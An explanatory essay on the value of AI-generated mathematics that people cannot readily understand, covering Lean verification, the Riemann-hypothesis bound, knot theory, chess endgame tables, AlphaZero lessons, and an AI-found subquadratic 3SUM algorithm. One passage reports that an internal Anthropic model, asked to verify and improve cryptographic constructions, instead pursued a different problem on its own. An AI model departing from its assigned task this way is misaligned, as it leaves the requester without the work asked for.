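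In an article for Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman calls trusting Lean an appeal to authority. He also describes telling a famous mathematician about a problem he was working on. The mathematician quickly saw that the result would need certain assumptions, a conclusion that had taken Friedman and his adviser several months to reach. Friedman attributes the difference to years of forming mental pictures and then questioning them. Someone who only checks a certificate that the result is correct does not get that practice.

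De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians already rely on authority outside their own fields. But if a proof is unreadable, no reader, however determined, can stop relying on trust.

### People who only need the theorem

Most people who use mathematics never study the proofs. Hales says that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". An engineer who relies on a theorem to design a bridge needs it to be true, and a beautiful proof with a mistake in it doesn't help with that.

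Jaffe and Quinn (1994) make a related point in replying to Thurston in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*. They accept much of what he says about teaching and communication but think he neglects the written record, where readers should be able to see what somebody has proved. They suggest that his description may suit other sciences better, because those have far less effective ways of making results reliable.

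The Riemann hypothesis shows what correctness alone can provide. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that, if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by less than

√x · ln x / (8π)

for every x from 2,657 upwards. For x = 10³⁰, this fixes the number of primes to within one part in five trillion. The "if" is now gone, and anyone who needs the bound can use it without reading the AI's proof. DeMillo and Lipton object that no one systematically goes through mathematics removing such "if" clauses. That may be so, but a person who needs one particular result only has to remove one of them. Their claim that an unreadable proof has a usefulness of "effectively zero" is therefore too strong.

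Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, points out that people already run software without understanding how it works. Anyone can train a neural network to beat a grandmaster or tell cats from dogs, but no human can look at the chess network's numbers and explain the insight it uses.

A theorem is safer to use without understanding than a neural network, because it comes with conditions that tell users where the guarantee ends. Schoenfeld's bound applies from 2,657 upward, and users can respect that limit without understanding the proof. The cat detector comes with no such conditions, so its users may find out only by accident that it fails on photographs taken at night. Understanding is least necessary when a complete check covers exactly the cases where people will use the result, and it becomes more valuable the further they go beyond what they have checked.

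### Using an opaque system for suggestions

Scientists can benefit from a system that nobody understands without trusting it. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) relies on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between how people come up with an idea and how they justify it. If scientists treat a network's output as a finding, they need reasons to believe it, and they can't inspect how the network produced it. But they can instead use the output as a hint about where to look, then justify whatever they find there in the usual way.

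His main example comes from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots, but had only a vague idea of what it was. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property called the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so a connection probably existed. They then tested how much each measurement affected the prediction and found that three had the most effect. The mathematicians used those three to work out a conjecture by hand. The first version was false for some knots, but they proved a corrected one.

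People can accept that theorem without trusting the network, even if the network was right for bad reasons. Duede's approach is therefore a good choice whenever independent justification is practical. It is less helpful for a strategy whose value depends on a judgement that people can't confirm in any other way, such as AlphaGo's choice of move 37.

### Learning from a perfect player

If people can come to understand a strategy after they start using it, they lose less by accepting it early. Chess players and computer scientists tried this in the 1980s with endgame tables, which give perfect moves but no reasons.

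Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, warned that people would be unable to supervise machines in places like power stations and air traffic control if they couldn't understand how the machines worked. He wanted programs to stay inside what he called the "human window", where a person can still follow the reasoning, even if they performed less well as a result. Endgame tables were a harmless example of a program well outside that window.

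Ken Thompson's table for two bishops against a knight showed that the bishops usually win, though players had long thought many of these positions were drawn. Endgame expert John Roycroft studied the ending with the table's help in a project with Michie, but did not master it. Computer-generated rules could be hard to understand too. Ross Quinlan wrote a program that turned positions with a rook against a knight into a decision tree, a series of simple questions. The tree gave correct answers, but chess experts could make little sense of its questions. Alen Shapiro had more success with another ending because a chess player first divided the problem into smaller parts that made sense to people.

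People can still learn from the tables. In the 1990s the grandmaster John Nunn studied tables for several endings at length and wrote books explaining how to play them. But it took an exceptional player a great deal of work to learn something about a few small endings.

The study that taught AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters is a more recent attempt. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the study, reports each player's results. Each player first solved 12 to 16 puzzles, four for each idea. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations, which came with no explanation in words, and solved the same number of new puzzles.

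| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's move before | Matched it after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. The new puzzles may also have been easier, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers.

One lesson, about gaining space even at the cost of a pawn, failed. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle of this kind before the lesson, but afterwards rejected its move in a new position because Black could reply with a rook move that tried to keep the extra material. The rook would be badly placed there, according to AlphaZero's evaluation. Schut and colleagues also noticed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another, perhaps because they were more used to their own strategies.

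The puzzles tested whether a player could find the right move. Understanding also requires knowing when the idea would fail, and testing that would take pairs of similar positions where the idea works in one but not the other. The study is still encouraging because it suggests that the best human players can learn at least some of what AlphaZero learned.

### An AI's proof that people came to understand

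The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of numbers contains three that add up to 0, such as −5, 2 and 3. The method students learn takes about n² steps for n numbers, and many researchers had assumed that no method could be substantially faster. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, proved that about n^1.9992 steps are enough. They made a similar improvement for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

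An internal Anthropic model found the key algorithm. An employee had asked it to verify and improve cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve the problem, in a session of 16 million tokens (short pieces of text) without any human input. In September 2026 Anthropic shared the algorithm with Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams and offered them compensation. They worked to understand it, simplified and strengthened it, and published the paper in early October. Anthropic had the main results checked in Lean only after Alman and Vassilevska Williams had finished writing.

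The algorithm is currently useless for solving 3SUM. With a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n², and the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for n^1.9992 to be half of n². These figures also leave out some enormous constants in the running time. Someone who relied on the old assumption needs to know only that it is false, but almost every other use of the result depends on understanding the idea.

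Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM into the problem of finding which pairs of sets share a member. Two matrices can record the sets, and each entry in their product counts the members that two sets share. The new algorithm calculates only the entries that are needed and saves work by using the same multiplications for many of them.

Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, published nine days later, reduce the central trick to school algebra. Suppose one entry is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. Set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂. For j = 1, 2 and 3, calculate

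(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ = (x₁ + x₂)yⱼ + x₁qⱼ + pⱼqⱼ.

Adding the three results cancels the terms x₁qⱼ because the three q's add up to 0. Subtracting (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) then leaves p₁q₁ + p₂q₂.

For a single entry, this takes seven multiplications instead of two. But the x's and y's can be anything, and a clever choice lets many entries share the first six products. In the smallest version that Karingula and Lovett use in their proof, each shared product is used for 81 entries, so calculating every entry takes about 1.07 multiplications per entry instead of 2. The algorithm repeats this at smaller and smaller scales and skips any product that isn't needed for the wanted entries.

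Alman and Vassilevska Williams understand the algorithm, so they can say where it stops working. It works only for very thin matrices, with up to about N^0.12 columns for N rows, or about five columns for a million rows. Beyond that limit, preparing the sums to be multiplied already takes as long as writing out the whole product. The method also doesn't give a faster way to find four numbers that add up to 0.

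They could also reuse the idea. They turned the algorithm into one that prepares the matrices in advance and then answers questions about single entries as they arrive, which disproved three more conjectures. They also know which steps lose most of the saving. For example, one step towards the shortest-routes result keeps only a third of the saving, and they explain how to avoid that loss.

Both teams chose clarity over a stronger result. While working with Claude, Alman and Vassilevska Williams found slightly faster but much more complicated algorithms and chose to leave them out. Karingula and Lovett accepted a weaker result to get a simpler proof, and used a large group of AI agents to look for simplifications. AI can therefore help people understand a result as well as produce it. In this case, publishing the AI's discovery didn't discourage others from looking for a better explanation.

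This case was probably easier than most, because the algorithm builds on an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. Even so, the work took two leading experts about a month. At that rate, the 372 problems covered by OpenAI's October release would take two people 31 years. Many mathematicians can share the work, but DeMillo and Lipton are right that human attention is limited, so people will have to choose which results are worth understanding.
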